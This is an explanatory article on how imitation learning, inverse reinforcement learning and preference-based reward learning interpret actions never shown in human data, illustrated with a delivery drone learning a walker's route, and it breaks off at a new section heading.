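# What learning systems conclude from behavior humans never demonstrate

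## Demonstrations, learned rewards and the actions nobody took

Many machine-learning systems learn their behavior from people, either from recordings of what people did (demonstrations) or from people's choices between two options. These data cover a small part of what a system could do, but the system must still handle the rest in some way. Suppose a person walks from a gate to an office every morning, always by a path that takes ten minutes. Crossing the lawn would take six minutes, and the long road would take fourteen. Flying over the roof would take two, but only a drone could do that. A delivery drone now learns its route from recordings of these walks, which show only the path.

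The walker has a different reason for not taking each of the other routes, and a recording of the walk shows none of these reasons. The walker keeps off the lawn because a nursery school uses it as a playground, avoids the road only because it is slower, and doesn't go over the roof because the walker can't fly. Anyone who knew this would want the drone to fly over the roof, use the path or the road when the wind up there is too strong, and never cross the lawn.

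### Four readings of an absence

An *untried action* is one that does not occur in the human data a system learns from. The term also covers states nobody reached and, for chatbots, answers nobody gave. An action's absence from the data can mean several things.

On the *prohibition* reading, the person considers the action off limits, and this reading is correct for the lawn. A drone that misses this will take the lawn route on the next windy day, because it takes six minutes instead of ten, and will fly at head height through a playground.

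Under the *indifference* reading, the person attaches no special penalty to the action and leaves it out because of ordinary inconvenience or habit. This reading fits the road. If the drone mistakes indifference for prohibition, it makes no difference on most days, because the drone has faster routes anyway. But when wind rules out the roof and builders close the path, the drone delivers nothing even though the road is open.

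*Incapacity* means that the person could not do the thing, did not know of it or did not notice it. A drone that concludes the roof is forbidden, or that the walker considered that route and disliked it, spends ten minutes on a two-minute trip. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe the general form of this error in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. When a bias repeatedly keeps someone from a preferred option, an observer may conclude that the person does not want it. Their example is a daily smoker who wishes to quit. The observer can also be wrong about what the person is able to do. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a paper on human-robot teams, examines demonstrations that look like poor choices only because the human and robot have mistaken models of each other's capabilities.

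The remaining case is *chance omission*, where the action is missing only because the sample is small. If the walker took the road on one morning in fifty, at random, there would be about a two in three chance that twenty recorded mornings didn't include it ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$). More recordings solve this problem but don't help with incapacity, since even ten thousand mornings wouldn't show the walker flying over the roof.

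No single rule works for all three routes. A drone that treats every undemonstrated route as forbidden keeps the children safe but needlessly gives up the roof and the road, while one that treats none as forbidden will eventually cross the lawn. The learner also cannot infer the reasons from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behavior does not uniquely determine both what the person wants and how they go about getting it.

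### States, actions, policies and rewards

Researchers describe these problems using terms from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A *state* $s$ is the situation at a given moment, such as standing at the gate, and an *action* $a$ is something the system can do in it, such as setting off across the lawn. For convenience, we treat the choice of a whole route in the walking example as one action. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, so the walker, who always takes the path, has $\pi(\text{path} \mid \text{gate}) = 1$.

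A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state or action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat: the state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For the drone, the simplest reward would be minus the minutes of the trip. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

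$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total matters more than any single step. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, a state with a low immediate reward can still be valuable if it usually leads to states with high ones.

The *support* is the set of states, actions or answers that the data-generating process produces with nonzero probability. At the gate, it is $\{a : \pi_\beta(a \mid \text{gate}) > 0\}$, where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy behind the recordings. This set excludes the roof, which the walker has zero probability of choosing, but includes a road the walker takes one morning in fifty, even if no recording shows it.

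### Copying the walker, or inferring what the walker wants

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behavior. Its simplest version, behavior cloning, treats the recordings as pairs of a state and the action taken there, and adjusts the policy to make those actions as probable as possible:

$$\min_\pi \; -\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Learning from demonstrations is appealing because nobody has to write down what good behavior consists of. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. For the drone, though, the probabilities at the gate must add up to 1, so training that raises the path's probability toward 1 lowers those of the lawn, the road and the roof toward 0, without distinguishing among the three.

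*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward function from the behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) explains the motive using self-driving cars. A programmer who writes the reward by hand must list everything that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. It is easier to record drivers and infer the reward from what they do. A machine with a different body can also use an inferred reward. If the drone learned that the walker wants to arrive quickly and keep clear of the children, it could do both by flying.

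In its strictest form, IRL assumes that the person picked the best available option $c^*$, which gives a list of inequalities:

$$r(c^*) \geq r(c) \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

Here $C$ is the *choice set*, the options the learner assumes the person was choosing among. The walks are evidence about the roof only if $C$ includes it, in which case they suggest that the roof is no better than the path. Nobody observes the choice set in demonstrations, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) warn in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a learner may guess it wrongly and so infer a worse reward. Even with the right choice set, many rewards remain possible. As Alexander notes, a reward of zero for everything satisfies all the inequalities and makes any behavior optimal.

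People also make mistakes, so most later work softens the inequalities into probabilities. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a rationality parameter $\beta$:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and when $\beta$ is large, the person picks the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for someone whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. If only time mattered, such a person would take the lawn more often than the path, so a long run of mornings on the path is evidence that something other than time counts against the lawn. The model also blurs two of the four readings. It gives every option in the choice set a nonzero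 probability, so if the walker merely finds a road slow, a long enough series of recordings would eventually include it.

### Learning from comparisons

Instead of watching the walker, the drone's designers could show people two routes and ask which is better. The choice set is then explicit: it contains the two routes on the screen. The standard model of such answers, the *Bradley-Terry model*, is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$:

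$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $A \succ B$ means that a person prefers route $A$ to route $B$, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two routes' scores, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in score into a probability. Only differences matter. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

Comparisons can cover actions that demonstrations cannot, because people can judge things they are unable to do, such as flying over a roof. But a comparison only provides information about the differences between its options. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person prefers going around the rug to crossing it, that preference rules out every reward function that favors walking on the rug. Because both routes end at the goal, it doesn't show whether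 reaching the goal is good.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies the method to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model by RL so that its answers score higher. The state is the user's prompt $x$, and the action is the whole answer $y$. Leading models are now trained in several stages, including RLHF and RL on tasks whose answers a program can check.

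The reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that chases its scores without limit can end up far from anything people compared. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the language model as it was before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

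(Many texts write $\beta$ for the weight $\lambda$. It has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) The *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. If a reference walker takes the path nine times in ten and the road once, and a new policy takes each half the time, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. If $P$ gives any probability to something that $Q$ never does, the divergence is infinite. For example, a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the lawn is infinitely far from a walker who never leaves the path. Language models give every possible next word some probability, so the penalty on a strange answer is finite and a high enough score can outweigh it.

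### Learning from records without trying anything

*Offline reinforcement learning* starts from a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states, and looks for the best policy it can find without any new trials. This restriction makes sense in medicine, where, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, hospitals have plenty of treatment histories but cannot let a half-trained policy loose on patients. Unlike imitation, offline reinforcement learning is meant to do better than the people in the log, so it must answer what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, or "what if" questions. The log shows that the path took ten minutes, but the system has to estimate the time for the roof without a flight to measure it. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field's dominant answer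 has been *pessimism*, which values uncertain or untried actions at the low end of what the data allow.

"Not in the data" can describe two different situations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes out-of-distribution (OOD) actions, which fall outside the support at a state the data do contain, from OOD states, which are missing from the data altogether. Flying up at the gate is an untried action in a familiar state, while hovering over the middle of the lawn is a state nobody ever reached. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) stresses that whether an action counts as untried depends on where the system is. For example, turning left may be routine at the gate but never tried at the office door.

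A learner can infer different things from an option the walker declined and a situation the walker never faced. Every morning at the gate, the walker could have crossed the lawn and chose not to, which is evidence of some kind. A learner may infer from the recordings that the lawn is a bad place to be, but they contain no example of how to get off it, because the walker was never in the middle of it.

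According to Mao and colleagues, a system can reach such a state by taking an untried action, but also through chance events in the environment or outside disturbances such as wind or human interference. A gust can carry the drone from the path to the playground even if the drone does exactly what the walker did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how slight deviations from an expert's behavior lead a cloned policy, over time, into places the expert rarely or never visited.

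### Why there is always some behavior

The drone over the lawn will do something, because a trained policy is a function that returns action probabilities adding up to one for any state it receives. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers to fit the recorded states, and those same numbers determine its output in every other state. *Learning from Observation* (2025), another survey, says that a cloned policy "may hallucinate actions" in states the demonstrations lack. For the drone to hover in place or call a human operator, someone has to build in those behaviors and a way to detect unfamiliar situations.

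Learned rewards have the same property. Suppose the drone's designers assume that a route's reward depends on its minutes, on whether it crosses the playground, and on its height above head level:

$$r = -(w_1 \cdot \text{minutes} + w_2 \cdot \text{playground} + w_3 \cdot \text{height}).$$

The designers sensibly restrict the choice set to routes a person can walk. Every route in it has height zero, so the recordings fit equally well with any value of $w_3$, and training leaves that weight where it started. If it started at zero, the drone flies over the roof. If it started at a penalty of five per meter, flying over a ten-meter roof scores worse than any route on the ground, and the drone keeps to the path. Designers commonly add a penalty on large weights to keep a model simple. Here, that penalty would pull $w_3$ to zero and send the drone over the roof, although the designers didn't add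 it to influence flying.

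## What the data can and cannot settle about untried actions

No number of recorded walks could have determined the weight the drone gives to height. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one candidate, and *partly identifiable* if several candidates would still fit. How much remains undetermined depends on the kind of data the learner has and on how it assumes the person chooses.

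### A walker who always picks the best route

If the walker always picks the best route, a learner that sees the walker take the path every morning can infer only that neither the lawn nor the road is better than the path. Each could be slightly worse or far worse.

Designers can learn more from these inequalities by adding what they already know. Suppose they know that each minute lowers the walker's reward by one unit, and they let every route carry an extra penalty $p$. The lawn takes six minutes and the path ten, so the walker's choice requires $-6 - p_{\text{lawn}} \leq -10$, or a penalty of at least 4. The road takes fourteen minutes, so $-14 - p_{\text{road}} \leq -10$ holds whether the penalty is zero or a thousand. The recordings now show that the walker avoids the lawn for some reason other than time, but the road could be forbidden or merely slow.

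The same reasoning extends to behavior with many steps. Ng and Russell characterized all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates their condition for a finite set of states:

$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state. The matrix $T_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the demonstrated policy, and $T_a$ holds the corresponding probabilities for always taking action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state, which is the expected discounted total reward from following the demonstrated policy from there. So the condition requires that taking $a$ once and then returning to the demonstrated policy never yields a higher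 expected total than following that policy throughout.

The all-zero reward, which describes someone who cares about nothing, also passes this test. Such a person may behave in any way, including exactly like someone who loves the path. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a method that always recognized the indifferent person would therefore misjudge some people with real preferences.

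The size of the remaining set depends heavily on the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures it for rewards with two weights by testing a dense grid of candidate weights and calculating the share that satisfies every constraint. Some grid-world layouts leave only a thin wedge of candidates, and others a much larger region. The paper attributes the difference to the layout, not to the amount of feedback.

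The recordings constrain rewards even less in states the walker could reach but never does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an optimal walker's recordings restrict these rewards only by requiring that the steps leading into those states not become attractive. Suppose a learned reward gives a one-time bonus of 100 for reaching the middle of the lawn and a penalty of 200 for stepping onto the grass. It fits the recordings because the penalty outweighs the bonus on a trip from the gate. But once a gust has blown the drone over the edge of the lawn, the penalty is in the past, and the drone does best by heading for the middle.

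Skalse and colleagues also assume that when several actions are tied for best, an optimal walker takes each of them some of the time. Under that assumption, if unlimited recordings never show the walker crossing the lawn, crossing it must be strictly worse than taking the path. Without the assumption, we can conclude only that crossing the lawn is no better, since the walker may always break ties the same way.

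### A walker who makes mistakes

Mistakes carry information that perfect behavior lacks. If the walker is Boltzmann-rational, the ratio of two actions' frequencies measures the difference between them:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \beta\,\big[A(s,a) - A(s,b)\big].$$

The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, minus the best total available from that state. If the walker takes the path nine times for every lawn crossing, the path's advantage is higher by $\ln 9 / \beta \approx 2.2/\beta$. Unlimited recordings would include the lawn and the road, each at its own rate. Because a walker with a constant reward would choose at random, such a reward also no longer explains every behavior, as *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes for maximum-entropy models, a closely related family.

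For a Boltzmann-rational walker with a known $\beta$, Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited recordings fix the reward except for three kinds of change. (If $\beta$ is unknown, the overall scale is open too, since doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same behavior.)

One of these changes is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, with zero at the end of the task. Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 at a tree beside the path and zero elsewhere, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Reaching the tree adds 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 5 one step later, or 4.5 after discounting. The two cancel, so the walker has no reason to act differently. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that no recording can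 reveal such a change, because choices depend only on differences in value between the options in a state, and shaping shifts the values of all the options equally. A low learned reward for a single step therefore doesn't show that the person dislikes that step.

The data also allow *redistribution over successor states*, which applies when an action can have several outcomes and the reward depends on the outcome. Suppose that on one narrow stretch the walker stumbles onto the grass one time in ten. The true reward is 0 for staying on the path and −10 for landing on the grass, an average of −1. A reward of −2 for staying on the path and +8 for landing on the grass has the same average and predicts the same behavior, even though it rewards stumbling onto the grass.

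Finally, the reward can take any value on *unreachable transitions*, the moves no sequence of the walker's actions could produce, such as hovering above the roof. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous states and actions. In that setting, the data still cannot rule out potential shaping or changes to the reward in places the demonstrator visits with probability zero.

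The difference between the two walkers matters most for the lawn, which is reachable but unattractive. Unlimited recordings of a Boltzmann-rational walker would show how bad the lawn is, while recordings of an optimal walker would only put a bound on how bad it is.

### What a thousand mornings are worth

Real recordings end. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, nearly all on the path and none on the lawn. If the walker has probability $p$ of crossing the lawn on any morning, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no crossing is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds about 0.003, so with 95 percent confidence the lawn's frequency is at most about 3 in 1,000. The Boltzmann formula turns that into a bound on the reward:

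$$r(\text{path}) - r(\text{lawn}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{0.997}{0.003} \;\approx\; \frac{5.8}{\beta}.$$

There is no bound in the other direction, because $p$ could be arbitrarily close to zero.

To put this in minutes, let $\beta$ be 1 per minute, so that each extra minute makes a route about 2.7 times less likely relative to the others. The walker would then take the road, which is four minutes slower than the path, on about 18 mornings in 1,000. The lawn is at least 5.8 minutes worse than the path overall. Since it saves four minutes, the walker must dislike something about it at least as much as 9.8 minutes of walking.

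That something could be wet shoes. If the walker considers wet shoes as bad as losing 12 minutes, crossing the lawn is 8 minutes worse on balance, and the probability of seeing no crossing in 1,000 mornings is 0.72. If the walker is thinking of the children and considers a crossing as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, that probability is practically 1. The recordings are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the reason is the children as if it is wet shoes, which is hardly any evidence. More data help very slowly. A million mornings without a crossing, about 2,700 years' worth, would raise the bound only to $12.7/\beta$.

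The fit keeps improving as the lawn's reward falls, so the best-fitting reward is minus infinity. Any finite value from training reflects a penalty on large weights, a limit on the reward or the moment training stopped. The calculation also assumes that the walker follows the Boltzmann formula, but Skalse and colleagues caution that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. A walker who has never thought of crossing the lawn would leave the same recordings as one who avoids it on purpose.

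### Chains of comparisons

With comparisons, designers don't have to wait for a rare mistake, because they can ask about the lawn. Skalse and colleagues consider an idealized case in which people compare every possible stretch of behavior, without limit and with Boltzmann noise in their answers. These comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, because they include comparisons of a single step with doing nothing. Here too the result depends on the noise, since how often people's answers disagree shows how far apart two options are, while noiseless answers would give only the order of the options.

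Datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of options. Suppose people have compared walking on the path with walking on the road and, separately, flying over the roof with flying around a bell tower. Adding 100 to both flying scores doesn't change the predicted answer to either comparison, so the data do not show whether flying is better than walking. The comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each option and a line between any two that people have compared. *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) cites a classical result that the Bradley-Terry scores are identifiable if and only if this graph is connected. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that the scores also need one convention, such as summing to zero, because the model determines only the differences between them.

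Comparing the roof with the path would join the two groups. The difference between the roof and the road then follows without anyone comparing them directly:

$$r_{\text{roof}} - r_{\text{road}} = (r_{\text{roof}} - r_{\text{path}}) + (r_{\text{path}} - r_{\text{road}}).$$

If nobody has compared an untried action with any other option, and each option has its own separate score, the data are consistent with any score for that action.

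With finitely many answers, a connected graph does not guarantee finite best-fitting scores. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) cites a stronger condition that Ford proved in 1957. If each line in the graph is replaced with arrows from winners to losers, a finite best-fitting set of scores exists only if one can follow arrows from any option to any other. If the lawn loses every comparison, no arrow leads out of it, and its best-fitting score goes to minus infinity, as it did after a thousand mornings on the path. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes the opposite case, in which an undefeated option gets a score of plus infinity.

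The same problem arises with chatbots. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, gives the example of a dataset in which people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. A reward model will still score poems and programs on the same scale, but these data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

### Two rewards that fit every recording

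Since demonstrations rarely single out one reward, many theorists study the *feasible reward set*, which contains all the reward functions under which the observed behavior is optimal, or close enough to optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work out this set for several imperfect demonstrators. For demonstrator $k$, the learner has $d_k(s,a)$, the discounted share of time the person spends on each state-action pair, and an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far the person falls short of the best possible behavior. A reward stays in the set if

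$$\max_{d}\; r^\top d \;-\; r^\top d_k \;\leq\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $r^\top d$ is the average reward of someone who divides their time according to $d$. To put all candidates on one scale, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be nonnegative and to add up to 1.

Two very different rewards always make every demonstrator optimal. The *observed-only reward* splits the total equally among the pairs that any demonstrator visited and gives zero to everything else. Each demonstrator spends all their time on visited pairs, so they collect as much as anyone could. The *uniform reward* gives every pair the same amount, so all behavior is equally good. Kim and colleagues call rewards like this one "degenerate" because they do not distinguish the demonstrators from anybody else.

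At the gate, with four routes and only the path observed, the observed-only reward is 1 for the path and 0 for the lawn, the road and the roof. The uniform reward is a quarter for each. An untaken route is therefore worthless under the first reward and as good as the path under the second. Both rewards, and any blend of them, fit ten thousand mornings of people taking the path as well as they fit one.

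A new demonstrator can shrink the set. Let $\alpha$ be the share of time the newcomer spends on pairs nobody had visited before, and let $n$ be the number of pairs already visited. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if the newcomer's limit $\epsilon'$ satisfies

$$\epsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

The proof uses the observed-only reward, under which the newcomer earns nothing during the share $\alpha$ and falls short of the best by exactly $\alpha/n$. If the designers trust the newcomer to do better than that, they must discard this reward. For example, suppose only the path had appeared before, so $n = 1$, and a second walker takes the road on half of all mornings. Then $\alpha/n = 0.5$, so designers who believe this walker's choices are within 0.1 of the best must discard the observed-only reward.

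The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A newcomer shrinks the set exactly when that person would fall short by more than $\epsilon'$ under some reward still in the set, which can happen even if the newcomer takes no new actions. If the first walker's limit was a loose 0.5, a second walker who takes the same path with a limit of zero removes every reward that ranks another route above that path.

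However, no newcomer of this kind can rule out the uniform reward, under which nobody falls short. Watching someone take an untried action can refute the idea that the action is worthless, but ruling out the uniform reward takes evidence that some behavior is worse than other behavior. Kim and colleagues show how comparisons between demonstrators provide that evidence. If one demonstrator beats a second by at least 0.2, and the second beats a third by at least 0.3, every remaining reward must put the best and worst behavior at least 0.5 apart. Knowing that one demonstrator is bad is also enough. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines a feasible set for people whose shortfall lies in a known range, and if the bottom of that range is above zero, the set excludes the uniform reward.

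In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, demonstrators skip shortcuts because they don't know about them. The 20-by-20 grid has 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knows only one. The comparison method, maximum-entropy IRL, fits a single reward to everyone's pooled behavior, so a shortcut that nearly everyone walks past looks unattractive. The shortfall of truly optimal behavior under this learned reward falls only from 0.564 with one demonstrator to 0.550 with twenty. With the feasible-set method, which allows each demonstrator some shortfall, the figure drops from 0.389 to 0.043.

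To choose a single reward from the set, the method picks the one that most favors the demonstrators over a baseline policy the designers assume to be much worse. It also needs the limits $\epsilon_k$, which may be unknown in practice. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

Designers can also settle the matter by adding a rule. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as sharply as possible. Kim and colleagues describe a penalty that requires every unvisited pair to be worse than the best available action by a margin $\delta$. Anyone who spends a share $m$ of their time on unvisited pairs then falls short by at least $\delta m$ minus the smallest of the demonstrators' limits. The penalty rules out the uniform reward, but it also ranks the road and the roof below the path along with the lawn, and the designers choose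 the size of the margin.

### When nobody knows where the other actions lead

So far the learner has known what each action does, but with only a fixed log it may not. Suppose an alley branches off the path and nobody in the recordings ever enters it. It might reach the office in three minutes or end at a wall. A walker who cares only about time would have taken a shortcut, so the reward "minus the minutes" fits the recordings if the alley is a dead end but not if it is a shortcut.

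*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) deals with this by replacing the feasible set with two sets that can be determined from the log. The inner set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal in every world consistent with the log, and the outer set contains those that do so in at least one such world. The true feasible set lies between them. "Minus the minutes" is in the outer set but not the inner one, so we cannot tell from the log whether it is feasible. A reward of 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for all others is in the inner set, because it makes the demonstrator optimal wherever the alley leads. A reward of 1 for entering the alley and 0 for everything else is in neither set.

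With finite data the learner has to estimate these sets, and Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO allows for estimation error by making the inner set smaller and the outer set larger. Designers can then use PIRLO to check a reward from another method, and the result is "fits", "doesn't fit" or "can't tell".

Lazzati and colleagues prove that if all the recordings come from one demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, no reward in the inner set gives an untried action a higher immediate reward than the demonstrator's own action in that state. This is because in one of the possible worlds, the alley leads to the same place as the next stretch of path. If entering it also earned more, the walker should have entered it, so that reward doesn't fit the walker's behavior in that world. A learner that accepts only rewards guaranteed to fit therefore ends up close to behavior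 cloning.

Knowing where the alley goes can lift this restriction. If the designers know it ends at a wall, a reward that makes the alley pleasant to walk in can still explain why someone trying to reach an office avoids it.

### When the ambiguity matters

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner faces the same task in the same environment with the same abilities. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they study leave open only differences between rewards that do not affect the optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons are an exception in environments that involve chance. Knowing that someone prefers arriving early to arriving late, and arriving late to never arriving, doesn't show whether they would risk never arriving for a chance to be early. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the actions a feasible reward favors in states the demonstrator never visits make no difference,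 because a policy that copies the demonstrator everywhere else will not reach those states. The uniform reward is useless even under these conditions, because it gives the learner no reason to take the path.

A small change in the environment can break the guarantee. On the narrow stretch, the walker stumbles onto the grass one time in ten, for an average reward of −1. Wind pushes the drone onto the grass two times in ten, so its true average there is −2. For any number $L$, a reward of $-(L+2)$ for staying on the path and $9L+8$ for the grass still fits the recordings, because it keeps the walker's average at −1, but it gives the drone an average of $L$. With $L = 100$, the learned reward makes this the best stretch of the route for the drone.

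Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards may depend on where an action leads, redistribution can give any values at all to the actions whose consequences have changed. New abilities are a bigger problem because they let the learner reach states for which the recordings contain no evidence. Its behavior there depends mostly on its built-in tendencies, such as the starting value of the drone's height weight. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study transfer to new environments and added constraints, where rewards that explain the same behavior can lead to different policies. Recordings from several environments can narrow the set of possible rewards, but a learner that must also infer hard constraints has even more explanations to choose from.

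Suppose a builder's fence closes the path and the wind is too strong to fly over the roof, so the drone must take either the road, which is slow, or the lawn, which is a playground full of children. The observed-only reward assigns zero to both routes, and the uniform reward assigns a quarter to each. Both rewards fit every recorded morning, but neither ranks one route above the other, so the choice depends on the software's tie-breaking rule.

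## How a learner weighs an option the person passed over

With the path fenced off, a learner can break the tie between the road and the lawn if it assumes something about how the walker chooses. *Bayesian* reward learning does this in three steps. The learner assumes a choice set, works out how likely the observed choice would be under each candidate reward, and then raises or lowers the probability of each candidate accordingly. In the form that Jeon and colleagues give, for a choice $c^*$ from a set $C$:

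$$P(r \mid c^*, C) \;\propto\; P(c^* \mid r, C)\; P(r).$$

$P(r)$ is the prior, the probability the learner assigned to the reward $r$ before seeing the choice. To compare two candidate rewards, the learner multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of the choice's probability under the first to its probability under the second.

### One walk past the lawn

Suppose the choice set contains the path (10 minutes), the lawn (6) and the road (14), and $\beta$ is 1 per minute. If the walker cares only about time, each route has a weight of $e^{-\text{minutes}}$. Scaled so that the path's weight is 1, the lawn's is $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and the road's is $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. The path is then an unlikely choice:

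$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{no penalty}) = \frac{1}{1 + 54.6 + 0.018} \approx 0.018.$$

Now suppose the walker minds crossing the lawn as much as 10 extra minutes of walking. The lawn counts as 16 minutes, its weight drops to $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$, and the path becomes the obvious choice:

$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{lawn penalty}) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.0025 + 0.018} \approx 0.980.$$

One walk on the path therefore favors the penalty by about 54 to 1. A learner that initially gave the penalty a 1 percent probability would raise it to just over a third after one walk and to 97 percent after two.

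Unlike avoiding the lawn, avoiding the road is very weak evidence of a penalty, because the road is slower and the walker had little reason to take it anyway. If we keep the lawn penalty and add a 10-minute penalty on the road, the probability of choosing the path only rises from 0.980 to 0.998. One walk on the path is therefore 1.018 times as likely with the road penalty as without it, and twenty such walks are about 1.4 times as likely.

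So the drone's choice on the day of the fence depends on its prior for the road penalty. Suppose the drone considers only two possibilities for each route separately, no penalty or a 10-minute penalty, and has seen twenty walks. It is now practically certain of the lawn penalty, so the lawn counts as 16 minutes. If it initially gave the road penalty a probability of 1 percent, the road counts as about 14.1 minutes on average, and the drone takes it. If it initially gave the road penalty 50 percent, that probability is now 59 percent, the road counts as 19.9 minutes on average, and the drone crosses the playground.

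Adding the roof to the choice set has a far larger effect. Flying takes 2 minutes, so without a penalty its weight is $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$, and the probability of choosing the path drops to about 0.0003. A 20-minute penalty on flying raises that probability back to 0.980. A single walk along the path is therefore about 2,900 times as likely with the penalty as without it, even though the walker stayed on the ground only because people can't fly. If the designers leave the roof out of the choice set, the ratio is exactly 1, because flying is not in the formula.

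We can see the pattern by comparing the path with just one other route. If that route would save $g$ minutes (a negative number if it is slower), and the candidate penalty is $p$ minutes, one walk on the path favors the penalty by

$$\frac{1 + e^{\beta g}}{1 + e^{\beta (g-p)}} \;<\; 1 + e^{\beta g}.$$

The limit on the right applies no matter how large the penalty is. With $\beta = 1$, the limit is about 56 for a route that saves four minutes and 1.02 for one that wastes four minutes. Refusing an option is informative only if the person could have taken it and had a reason to want it.

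The strength of this evidence also depends on how carefully the person chooses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same walk favors the lawn penalty by only about 1.4 to 1, because a walker this careless often misses the faster route by accident. Twenty walks in a row on the path would raise the ratio to about 1,200 to 1. But a walker with $\beta = 0.1$ takes the path on only 45 percent of mornings even with the lawn penalty, so twenty in a row would mainly suggest that the designers had set $\beta$ too low.

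All of this assumes that the walker is only trying to get to work. Someone who knew the drone was watching might choose a route to teach it something, and the same walk would then support different conclusions.

### Options the person never had

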